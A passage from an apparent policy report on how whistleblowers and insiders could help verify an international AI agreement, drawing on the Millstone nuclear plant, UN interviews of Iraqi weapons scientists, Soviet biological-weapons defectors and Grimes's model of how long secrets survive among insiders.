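Many hotlines do not work well enough to give a company this benefit. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Soltes sent enquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. About a fifth had an obstacle that would have hindered a report. This method does not rely on what companies claim, and a regulator could use it to test AI companies' channels at little cost.

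### What AI companies have

Outsiders know little about how AI companies handle internal reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, only OpenAI, of the seven companies graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy. It still received an overall grade of C, below Anthropic's C+. That edition came out before California's SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, so it is a poor guide to the current situation.

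Other developers, such as Microsoft, have described parts of their reporting systems. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. But without the full text of a company's reporting policy, someone considering a job there cannot check who would investigate a report or what would happen if an executive were accused.

AIWI's campaign asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then evidence of how well the systems work. The second request is more demanding, and Millstone shows why it matters. The plant had a concerns programme on paper throughout the years when its managers were punishing people for raising concerns. Employees would learn much more from the number of reports, the share confirmed and the number of retaliation complaints than from a policy. AI companies could publish these totals without revealing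 secrets about their models.

| Measure at Millstone | Closest counterpart for AI companies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employee concerns programme | Anonymous internal channels, which SB 53 requires for certain safety staff | OpenAI says that its process for AI safety concerns is not a formal investigation |
| Training for managers | Yearly written notice of rights under SB 53 | A notice does not teach a manager how to receive a report |
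| Review of discipline before it takes effect | None publicly known | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone independent reviewed OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 |
| Quarterly staff surveys | AIWI and Coventry University's survey of staff at six developers | No regulator makes the companies act on the results |
| Outside monitors | The 2026 pilot with METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The evaluators assessed safety systems, and OpenAI redacted some findings |
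| No restart without the regulator's approval | None in the United States | Developers need no operating licence that a regulator could withhold |

Of Millstone's reforms, the review board would be the easiest for AI companies to copy. It needs only a few senior people and a rule that no manager may dismiss or discipline anyone until the board has met. To be credible in a dispute like OpenAI's, it would also need at least one member from outside the company, which Millstone's board did not have. That member could confirm that the company had good reasons for a dismissal even if the company could not publish them.

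The last row of the table would be the hardest to copy. A government could bar a developer from releasing a powerful model or starting a very large training run until it shows that its staff feel free to report violations. A delay could cost the developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. But the regulator would need legal authority to stop the work and enough experts to judge when it could resume.

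Even with that power, the regulator could miss a small secret project. Millstone's monitors interviewed people from every work group and department. An AI developer could leave a group off the list, and the rest of the staff might truthfully say they felt free to speak. If the government had ordered the project, its regulator would be unlikely to look for that group.

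## Iraqi weapons scientists, 2002 to 2003: the offer of refuge abroad

When a government has ordered the secret work, the people who know about it may have to leave the country before they can speak safely. The United Nations planned for this in Iraq in the months before the 2003 war. Saddam Hussein's government said it had destroyed all its banned weapons. UN inspectors wanted to question the weapons scientists where Iraqi officials could not listen.

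### What the UN and the US Senate offered

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted in November 2002, gave two inspection bodies the right to privately interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, and allowed them to help interviewees and their family members travel. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons.

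The resolution did not specify where interviews would take place or what would happen to a scientist who asked for asylum. According to TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*, Cyprus agreed in January 2003 to host interviews but refused to grant asylum to the scientists or their families. Britain and the United States had earlier offered to take them. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei said he would interview scientists abroad if he was assured that they could get asylum or return safely (IAEA, 2002).

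According to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*, American officials wanted UNMOVIC to encourage scientists to defect, and some favoured taking weapons experts out of Iraq by force. Blix replied that his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were not "a defection agency".

US senators tried to offer the scientists the permanent home that the resolution did not. In late 2002 the Senate approved a bill to give refuge to as many as 500 weapons scientists and their families, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*. The Senate passed a new version on 20 March 2003, a day after the American attack began. The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* reported that the bill would give permanent residence to scientists who shared what they knew with the US government, with officials deciding case by case. The bill, the US Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of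 2003*, went to a House committee on 24 March and apparently never became law.

### How many scientists agreed to talk

The inspectors first tried to hold private interviews in Baghdad.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews requested | Accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March (inspectors leave) | 54 | 14 |

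The January figures come from UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) and a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). The next two come from UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) and Blix's speech to the Security Council, published by the United Nations. The last comes from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

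About a quarter of the requests therefore succeeded, but the timing suggests that the government strongly influenced people's decisions. On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept. Just before the next round of talks in February, Iraqi officials told UNMOVIC that three people who had refused had changed their minds. Seven of the ten acceptances counted on 7 March came in the previous week, when war was close and Iraq was trying to show that it was cooperating. The figures are a poor measure of how many scientists would have talked if they had been free to choose.

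In one of the interviews, a senior scientist spoke for about four hours with no Iraqi witness present, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*.

Nobody appears to have left Iraq under the resolution. TIME had reported in January that UNMOVIC would start inviting scientists to Cyprus within days, but on 7 March Blix was still planning to request interviews abroad "shortly". The inspectors withdrew 11 days later. Most scientists probably never received a formal invitation, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to make a credible offer of refuge than of how people respond to one.

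### Why scientists had reason to refuse

The best-known Iraqi defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the country's military industries. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors there. Iraq then admitted that it had deliberately misled them and handed over a large amount of new information. In February 1996 Kamel returned to Baghdad after Saddam Hussein promised to pardon him. Within days gunmen killed him and several of his relatives.

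Any scientist who considered leaving in 2003 could conclude from Kamel's death that an ordinary engineer would get no mercy, since marriage into the president's family had not protected Kamel. He had been safe in Jordan and chose to go back, which suggests that a refuge has to offer a life people are willing to stay for.

The scientists also had to think about relatives who stayed behind. The resolution used the term "family members" without defining it. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2002), a military commentary, pointed out that the Iraqi government also punished parents, aunts, uncles and cousins. A scientist who escaped with his wife and children might still leave 20 relatives within the government's reach. In the inequality from the first section, the expected loss from retaliation (R) includes harm to all these relatives, but the value of protection (P) covers only those who get out.

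According to Reuters, inspectors thought that government minders and tape recorders made scientists afraid to talk. Yet many scientists insisted on having a witness. They may have been following orders, but a witness also protected them by showing the government that they had revealed nothing. A scientist who spent four hours alone with inspectors could not prove that. If the inspectors then found a hidden document, he would be a suspect even if he had never mentioned it.

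Inspectors could reduce this danger by interviewing many more people. If a secret comes out after three people have private interviews, each of them is an obvious suspect, but if 200 people have interviews of the same length, suspicion is spread over all of them. Compulsory interviews would help further, because nobody would have to explain why they had agreed. But the inspectors could not force anyone to talk, and they depended on Iraq for names. UNMOVIC reported that Iraq's first list of weapons staff omitted people whom Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

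The way inspectors asked questions could also endanger interviewees, so a scientist would have been risking his family's safety on the skill of people he had never met. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says it was difficult to get information without exposing interviewees to undue risk if they made a mistake or accidentally embarrassed the regime. It also says that many inspectors asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, and that inspectors who had attended the same interview sometimes understood it very differently.

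Some scientists would have seen leaving as disloyal even if they had not been afraid. One scientist, Hamza, told reporters that he had refused an inspector's offer to help him leave and would never accept exile, and he compared the offer to the methods of the mafia, according to Dawn's *Inspectors acting like mafia*. He was still living in Iraq, where any other answer would have been dangerous, so his statement is weak evidence of what he wanted.

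Some American officials understood the problem of loyalty. One told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*) that scientists who hoped to help rebuild Iraq would prefer to talk to the UN, because they could then say they had not betrayed their country. But when the Senate passed the visa bill, its sponsor Joseph Biden praised scientists with "the courage to betray" Saddam's weapons programmes, which would not have reassured a scientist worried about looking like a traitor.

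### What the scientists' silence can show

Nobody found the weapons after the war, although beforehand it had been easy to assume that the scientists were hiding something. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that his inspectors had seen no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). An expert writing for openDemocracy concluded from the first report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched after the invasion, that Saddam Hussein had intended to have chemical weapons but had none.

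Many scientists may therefore have said nothing about an active programme because there was none. Fear would also have kept them silent, so we can't tell from this case whether they were afraid or had nothing to report.

The scientists did have smaller violations to report. Inspectors found 231 illegally imported missile engines, although Iraq had declared only 131, and concluded that one type of missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. But Iraq itself had supplied the test data that revealed the missile's range. These violations are too few, and too different from a hidden weapons programme, to show how well an offer of asylum persuades people with a serious secret to report it.

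The interviews could not settle whether Iraq had a secret programme, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that inspectors put the chance of a secret programme at 50%, and that all 14 people they interview would know about it if it existed. If each frightened scientist had a 5% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that all 14 would stay silent would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Their silence would lower the inspectors' estimate from 50% to only about 33%. If safety abroad raised each person's chance of talking to 30%, the chance that all 14 would stay silent would be under 1%, and their silence would lower the estimate to about 0.7%.

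Giving scientists refuge abroad can help their government if it is telling the truth. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but lacked the documents to prove it. The scientists who had taken part were among the few people who could confirm this, and the inspectors left before interviewing them. Blix warned that the regime had made every interview less credible, including any that supported its story. The scientists would have been more believable if they had been interviewed in Cyprus, with their families there too.

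But an offer of residence in a rich country may also attract false stories. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called "Curveball" sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the US government used his claims to argue for war. In 2011 he admitted to The Guardian that he had made the claims up. He said that he had wanted to bring down the regime and that his asylum did not depend on the story, so the case does not prove that the prospect of asylum caused the lie. But it shows how much damage one false witness can do when investigators cannot visit the place he describes. UNMOVIC's inspectors, who could visit, looked for the mobile laboratories and found none.

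It is also uncertain how much defectors contributed to the success of earlier inspections. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq* argues that the UN's successes in the 1990s came only after major defections, including Kamel's. Blix gave the inspectors more credit and said they had uncovered the biological weapons programme in 1995 despite Iraq's denials. Both probably contributed. The inspectors had collected enough evidence to put Iraq under pressure, and Kamel's defection made Iraq fear that he would reveal the rest.

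### Refugee status, informant visas and special acts

An insider who wants refuge today has three main legal routes, all narrow. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion. Whistleblowers usually have to base their claim on political opinion.

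Courts have accepted that exposing official wrongdoing can express a political opinion. In *Klinko* (2000), a Canadian appeal court held that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed one by complaining about corrupt officials, even though the Ukrainian state did not officially approve of corruption. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), a US appeals court said that reporting corrupt officials may count as political activity, but that reporting one's supervisors does not always count.

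Applicants for asylum in the United States must also show that their political opinion was a central reason for the persecution. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the US Board of Immigration Appeals told judges to consider whether the person's actions could be seen as opposition to corruption, whether that opposition motivated the persecutor, and how widespread corruption was in the government. An official who attacks a clerk for spoiling a profitable fraud may only want revenge, whereas a government that imprisons an engineer for revealing a secret AI project is more clearly punishing opposition to its policy.

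However, that government would probably treat the disclosure as a crime. Refugee law does not normally protect people from prosecution for ordinary crimes, so the engineer might have to show that the secrecy law was being used to punish dissent or that the sentence would be excessive. The convention also excludes people who have committed war crimes or crimes against humanity, which could rule out some of the weapons scientists with the most to reveal, but few AI engineers.

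The US S visa is for informants. Each year the government can grant up to 200 to people with critical information about a criminal organisation, and up to 50 to people with information about terrorism. A law enforcement agency must request the visa on the informant's behalf. Informants can stay for up to three years, must report to the authorities every quarter, and give up most of their rights to contest deportation. If their information contributes substantially to a case, they may later become permanent residents. The visa can also cover a spouse, children and parents.

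An engineer who exposed a ring of AI chip smugglers might qualify, but one who revealed that a foreign government had broken an AI agreement probably would not, because a government is not usually a criminal organisation under this law. Iraqi weapons scientists had the same problem, so the senators had good reason to propose a separate bill.

Congress can also pass a private act to give residence to a single family. In January 1997 Christoph Meili, a night guard at a Swiss bank, found that the bank was about to shred Nazi-era records that might have helped Holocaust survivors recover property. He took some and gave them to a Jewish organisation. He lost his job, received death threats, and faced an investigation for breaking bank secrecy law. That July a private act gave him, his wife and their two children permanent residence in the United States.

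Such acts are short. A similar bill for Marina Khalina and her son, printed in the Congressional Record, declared them permanent residents once they had paid their visa fees. Because Congress can set any terms, Meili did not have to prove that a democracy had persecuted him. But such an act comes after the disclosure and depends on public sympathy, so an engineer deciding whether to report could not count on it. Meili struggled in the United States and returned to Switzerland in 2009.

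### What asylum would add for AI staff

**A citizen of a hostile state** gains the most from an offer of asylum. Suppose an engineer in an authoritarian country knows that the government is secretly training a model that an international agreement forbids. If he reports it from home, he may face years in prison, with no whistleblower law to protect him. Asylum could spare him almost all of that risk.

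An engineer has to get out of his country first, however, and governments can make this difficult. According to press reports in 2025, the parent company of the Chinese developer DeepSeek held some employees' passports. An engineer already abroad, at a conference or on a posting, could accept the offer much more easily. A verifier might therefore reach more insiders by making the offer known to staff who travel than by trying to contact people inside a secret laboratory.

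**A foreign employee whose visa depends on the employer** may have to leave the country if she is fired for reporting a violation. An Indian engineer who reports a skipped safety test at a Californian developer has nothing to fear from the Indian government, so she is not a refugee. If the company fires her, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. An S visa would help only if a law enforcement agency wanted her as an informant in a criminal case.

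A foreign employee who reports a violation needs permission to stay in the country and work for any employer while her complaint is pending. The American government can already let skilled workers on H-1B visas stay and look for another job if they suffer retaliation for reporting breaches of the visa programme's own employment rules. Congress could extend that rule to reports about AI safety. The change would cost the government little and would probably help more people at American AI companies than any offer of asylum, because so many of their researchers are foreign.

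**A citizen at home** gains almost nothing from an offer of refuge abroad. An American engineer who reports her American employer risks losing her job and shares and being sued, and none of these amounts to persecution. Even a whistleblower who receives death threats, as four of the 30 in Beri and Baker did, usually needs police protection or help moving house more than a foreign residence permit.

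Asylum would matter to an AI engineer only if her own government wanted to punish her, and the countries most willing to take her in might be its rivals. Edward Snowden, who revealed secret US surveillance programmes in 2013, received asylum in Russia and later became a Russian citizen. This kept him out of an American prison but made it easier for critics to call him a traitor. An engineer who fled to a rival state with knowledge of secret model designs would face even greater suspicion. A neutral country would be a better refuge if it could resist American pressure to send her back.

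### Relatives, timing and promises made in advance

An offer like the one in Iraq would have to protect the relatives whom the government might punish, so the insider should choose whom to include. This could be expensive for the host country, which would have to admit 3,000 people if each of 500 scientists brought five relatives, or 10,500 if each brought 20. A large family that suddenly prepares to travel also attracts attention, so some insiders would still have to choose between leaving relatives behind and staying silent.

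The relatives should leave before the insider says anything the government could trace, so the host country has to approve the whole family in secret, before it knows how valuable the information is. The S visa works in roughly the opposite order, since an agency must first decide that it wants the informant. The Senate's bill would have been too late for the inspectors even if it had become law immediately, because they had already left Iraq.

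A named country would also have to promise residence in writing before the insider travels. An inspection body cannot do this, because only states can admit people. Even if an AI agreement contained an asylum clause, as some drafts do, its members would need to decide in advance which of them would take the insider and who would pay, and they would need to bind later governments. The rules can change quickly, even for someone who is already on the way. In November 2025, the US immigration service paused all asylum decisions after a shooting in Washington.

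To discourage invented stories, the promise of refuge should not depend on accusing anyone. An insider should be able to say "I know of no violation" and keep the residence permit, but should lose it for deliberate lies. Many people with nothing to report might then apply, so the host country would have to limit the offer to staff who had worked in relevant jobs. It would need a reliable list of employees to do that. Iraq did not give UNMOVIC such a list, and a state hiding an AI project would be just as reluctant to provide one.

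## The Soviet biological weapons programme: secrecy against thousands of insiders

Iraq may have had no secret programme for its scientists to reveal, but the Soviet Union had a very large one. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. At the time, it was beginning a massive expansion of its programme, as FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes. The treaty took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

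Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and pesticides. Ken Alibek, a doctor and army colonel, became its second-in-command in 1988. His book *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) puts the programme's workforce in the late 1980s at more than 60,000, about half of them at Biopreparat. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview from 1999, implies a lower total, since it estimates that the Defence Ministry's own sites employed about 15,000. Outsiders cannot check either figure because the official records are still secret.

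Biopreparat had no defectors for 16 years. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. Alibek fled to the United States in the autumn of 1992. CISSM (2019), a set of slides from an American research centre, calls them the first and second major defectors from the programme.

### What kept people quiet

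Many employees had only **partial knowledge** of what they were part of. Alibek trained at Omutninsk, a weapons plant disguised as a pesticide factory, where more than 10,000 people lived and worked. The workers who taught him to run the equipment did not know what the training was for. The plant later made a weapon from tularemia, an infectious disease, in a building where someone could spend a whole day in the outer offices without learning what happened in the sealed inner zones. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Alibek believed that only four of the country's senior leaders knew everything, and that the foreign minister was not one of them.

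These barriers worked much better against outsiders than against colleagues. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat's scientists picked up military secrets from army scientists while working or relaxing together. When a researcher died after infecting himself with the Marburg virus, the rules prohibited any report of the accident, but the news spread quickly through the network.

Some people worked out the truth and still said nothing. Early in 1990, Alibek asked Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, to sign a formal denial addressed to the American and British governments. Karpov told him he knew none of it was true, and then signed it.

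**Privilege** gave senior staff a lot to lose. Alibek earned as much as a government minister, and his rank brought benefits that most Soviet citizens did not have. Scientists also gained access to genetic engineering, which the state had long discouraged. Alibek and Handelman say that many were so eager to do this research that they overlooked its purpose. AI researchers may be similarly tempted if only a few companies have enough computing power for their work.

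**Patriotism** helped keep Alibek in the programme when he first tried to leave. Four months into his training, he wrote to his father, a wounded war veteran, asking him to petition the defence minister for a transfer. He posted the letter from a town five hours away, hoping that the KGB, the Soviet security service, would not read it. The minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek. His father was thrilled to get a letter from such a famous man. Alibek felt trapped at first, and then proud.

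**Belief that the United States was cheating** made it easier to break the treaty. When Alibek started work, a KGB officer told him about the treaty and said the United States had signed it too but was lying. The conversation lasted five minutes, and Alibek says no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that it spread false stories of a secret American programme after the real one ended in 1969, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They think the Soviet Union increased its production of anthrax weapons partly because its officials wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

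**Fear** discouraged even minor admissions. In 1983 Alibek caught tularemia after a leak at his plant. He treated himself at home with triple the usual dose of an antibiotic, because he expected his superiors to accuse him of hiding how serious the leak had been. After Pasechnik defected, an official at a crisis meeting proposed killing him. A KGB colonel cut the discussion short, which Alibek took to mean that the KGB needed no advice on the matter.

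### What each incentive could have changed

| What kept people quiet | Most relevant incentive | What stood in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Partial knowledge | Training | Training could explain the treaty, but not reveal work in closed buildings |
| Privilege | Financial rewards | Foreign money was little use to someone still living in the Soviet Union |
| Patriotism | Certification and hiring | The state ran the professions, and recruiters checked families for signs of disloyalty |
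| Belief that the rival was cheating | None of the six | Staff needed evidence about the rival |
| Fear | Asylum | Insiders had to get abroad first, and their relatives might have to stay behind |

Safety culture is missing from the table because an employer that is itself breaking a treaty has no reason to encourage reports about it.

Professional values troubled some recruits. Alibek had sworn a doctor's oath to do no harm, and another young doctor in his group asked him how they could do such work. But they had no medical body independent of the state to complain to. Both men stayed, and by the autumn of 1977 they had found a way to mass-produce brucellosis bacteria for weapons. Their professional training gave them a moral motive (M in the earlier inequality), but they had no safe way to act on it.

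Alibek stopped believing that the Americans were cheating when he saw their laboratories. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation to four American sites, expecting to find a hidden programme. One centre had two anthrax specialists, while he says the Soviet programme had 2,000. At a former weapons plant he picked up a dusty notebook from 1973. When a Soviet officer insisted on climbing a water tower to inspect it, Alibek felt the search had become absurd.

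Some of the officers remained suspicious even after seeing the evidence. But an AI agreement could allow each side's engineers to visit the other's laboratories, which would make it harder for a government to convince its staff that everyone cheats.

### What moved the two defectors

Alibek's memoir gives only a colleague's impression of Pasechnik. At their last meeting, Pasechnik seemed sad. He said he was 51, did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted to, and would soon have to retire. He could have been going through a moral crisis or an ordinary midlife crisis.

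The memoir gives more detail about his opportunity to defect. A French equipment manufacturer had invited Pasechnik to Paris, and Alibek had approved the trip. Pasechnik told the colleague travelling with him to stay an extra day, and disappeared. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. The case supports the earlier suggestion that a verifier should make its offers known to staff who travel, but it also shows how accepting such an offer may hurt an insider's family.

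By Alibek's account, after the American trip his superior, Yury Kalinin, added a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved that the Americans had a weapons programme. Alibek calls this the last straw, and he resigned from Biopreparat early in 1992. When Kalinin reminded him of his oath to the Soviet Union, Alibek replied that the country no longer existed. His loyalty to it (L in the inequality) was therefore much weaker before he told the West anything.

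After he resigned, his telephone began to click, police noted when he came and went, and a business contact warned him that he was carrying secrets in his head. Kazakhstan's defence ministry then offered to make him a general if he would run what he understood to be a new biological weapons programme, but he refused. Fear normally keeps insiders quiet, but when a government threatens people who have only resigned, they have less reason to stay silent.

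Money may have mattered too. In Washington, an American official had told Alibek's delegation that scientists in private companies could earn up to $200,000 a year. A leading Russian scientist earned about $100 a month at the time. Alibek then asked her whether he could find a job there. He says he was already making good money in business in Moscow, but he wrote his memoir after building a new career in the United States, so he had reason to emphasise principle over money.

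Pasechnik is a better example than Alibek of an insider who exposed a continuing violation, because Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had banned offensive work by the time Alibek defected. Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty. But Alibek gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

Pasechnik's report did not stop the work quickly. The American and British governments complained in private and kept his defection secret. A former American official later told Alibek that they had not wanted to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or endanger other arms control talks. The Soviet government replied with the denial that Karpov signed. Alibek and Handelman say weapons research continued for two more years.

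Compartmentalisation also limited what Pasechnik could prove. He had not taken part in producing weapons, so Soviet officials hoped that much of what he said would count as hearsay. In such a system, the people who know enough to give convincing evidence tend to be senior, and they have the most privileges to lose.

### A model of how long secrets last

A simple formula can estimate how likely a secret is to survive among many people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, devised one to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. He assumes that each insider has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, whether by accident or on purpose. As in the first section's example of colleagues who decide independently, the chance that at least one of N insiders exposes it within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes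 treats this figure as the yearly rate of exposure. The chance L that the secret comes out within t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each became public.

| Scandal | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
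| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He chose the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a group could have no more than 1,257 members if its chance of exposure over ten years was to stay below 5%.

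*Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published five weeks later, fixed a mistake in the original paper. The formula above holds only if the number of insiders stays constant. If it changes, one has to add up the yearly rates over time (strictly, integrate them). The original version implied that the total chance of exposure could fall as insiders died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of insiders.

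Biopreparat had about 30,000 staff at its peak, and Pasechnik defected 16 years after its founding. With these figures, the yearly leak rate is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^30,000, or about 0.115. Over 16 years this adds up to 1.85, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−1.85), or about 84%.

| Insiders | Years | p, per million | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 16 | 4.09 | 84% |
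| 3,000 | 16 | 4.09 | 18% |
| 300 | 2 | 4.09 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 2 | 245 | 13% |
| 300 | 2 | about 1,400 | 50% |

Under the model, the Soviet programme was unlikely to stay secret for as long as it did, but 300 people could almost certainly keep a secret for two years. For a group that small to have an even chance of exposure in that time, p would have to be about 0.0014, some 350 times Grimes's lowest estimate.

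The first result depends on Biopreparat having had 30,000 staff from the start, which it did not. If its staff had grown steadily from zero to 30,000, the corrected formula would give about 61% instead of 84%.

### Weaknesses of the model

Grimes's value of p comes from only three cases, all of which became public. Secrets that nobody ever exposed would lower the estimate, but researchers cannot count them. Grimes acknowledges this bias and argues that his other cautious choices probably outweigh it. The three cases also differ greatly. With the FBI figure, the chance of exposure for 300 people over two years is 13%, and p would have to rise only about sixfold for that chance to reach 50%.

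The number of people who knew is just as uncertain. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though he thought far fewer knew about the surveillance. If a tenth of them knew, each was about ten times as likely to expose it as he estimated. For 300 people who all know a secret, the formula would then put the chance of exposure over two years at about 2.4% instead of 0.2%.

The same problem affects the Soviet example in the opposite direction. Drivers, builders and many factory workers at Biopreparat had little to expose. If only 3,000 people understood that the agency was making weapons, and p stayed at 4 in a million, the chance of exposure over 16 years would fall from 84% to 18%.

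Insiders also influence one another. Grimes again treated exposures as independent events when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But after 16 years without a defector, the Soviet programme had two in three years, and scientists who stayed in Russia began to talk about their work. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably changed the risks and loyalties of thousands of people at once, which a model with a constant p can't represent.

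*Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes a better starting point, the philosopher Charles Pigden's view that a conspiracy is vulnerable when its members have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. Incentives to defect would therefore raise p and threats would lower it. All of Grimes's cases come from a democracy with a free press, so his p may be too high for a police state.

Finally, a single leak ends the conspiracy in the model, but the Soviet programme survived Pasechnik's. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is also uncertain. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Zilinskas, who later became one of the programme's historians, wrote in a 1980 report on the accident that no nation would be stupid enough to put a biological weapons plant near a large city.

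### Why team size matters as much as motivation

Despite these weaknesses, the model shows that the chance of exposure, when small, is roughly N × p × t. If an incentive makes each member of a secret team ten times as likely to report, a government can therefore cancel its effect by cutting the team to a tenth of its size.

Few incentives are that strong. In the American fraud cases described earlier, employees exposed about three times as large a share of frauds when they could claim an award as when they could not. Tripling Grimes's lowest p would raise the chance that someone in a group of 300 exposes the secret within two years from about 0.2% to 0.7%. The government could cancel that increase by reducing the team to 100.

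Grimes thinks lasting secrets probably depend more on how few people know them than on how discreet those people are. The violator also largely controls the size of the team, whereas outsiders can influence its members' motives only indirectly.

But a smaller team has disadvantages for the violator. Each member has to know more of the project, so one person's evidence would be more convincing than Pasechnik's was. The task also limits how small the team can be. The Soviet Union wanted hundreds of tons of anthrax, which required factories, engineers and guards. An AI project may need far fewer people, especially if AI systems do part of the work.

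The Soviet military sites show that stricter secrecy can keep even a large staff from talking. Zilinskas wrote in an earlier article that the insiders who came forward had described only the supposedly civilian part of the programme, and that the military part was larger and more important. By 2016 none of the officers who ran the programme had spoken about it publicly, except to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack.

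## Proposals to verify an international AI agreement through insiders

Both of the major defectors from the Soviet programme had to get abroad before they could tell a foreign government what they knew. Baker and colleagues propose that AI insiders instead meet regularly, near their own workplace, with the body that checks compliance with an agreement. The state or company being inspected would have to accept this in advance.

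Their working paper covers rules on very large AI projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months. One rule might require developers to test, before widely releasing a new model, how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The inspected party would declare how it uses its chips, and the verifier would look for false or missing declarations.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of check. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The hardware checks still need a lot of research, but states could start a whistleblower programme with little preparation.

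### Who would know of a violation

The officials who ordered a violation and the researchers who carried it out would always know something about it. Baker and colleagues list others who might know, depending on what the inspected party did.

| Violation | Others who might know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known project, such as an invented test result | Other engineers on the project; specialists who deceive the verifier's equipment |
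| Secret use of a known data centre | Staff who manage its computers; engineers on a lawful project that the developer alters as cover |
| A secret data centre | Builders, maintenance staff and guards; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The lists of contributors to three large models, mentioned in the first section, also show how many people did the core work.

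| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

Each developer decides who counts as a contributor, so the figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's total leaves out Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure for GPT-4. The lists probably also omit many people who could notice some violations, including data centre workers, suppliers' staff and the developers' own product teams.

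Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give newer author counts of 470 for GPT-5 and, among Chinese models, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They count 559 for Llama 3, 30 more than Baker and colleagues, who left out external collaborators.

These figures don't show how many people would know of a violation. Someone who prepared training data for a model may not know whether a colleague skipped a safety test. The developers also had no reason to keep their teams small, whereas a violator would probably accept slower progress for secrecy. The lower Chinese figures suggest that fewer than 200 people can build a strong model, if those lists are reasonably complete.

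Potential whistleblowers also include suppliers and data centre staff, especially when the violation requires a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at the main AI hardware companies, although only a small fraction do the core technical work. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because several layers of managers have to approve it and others test the result. A state that wanted to plant a weakness in its chips to defeat the verifier's checks would have to keep all of these people from revealing it.

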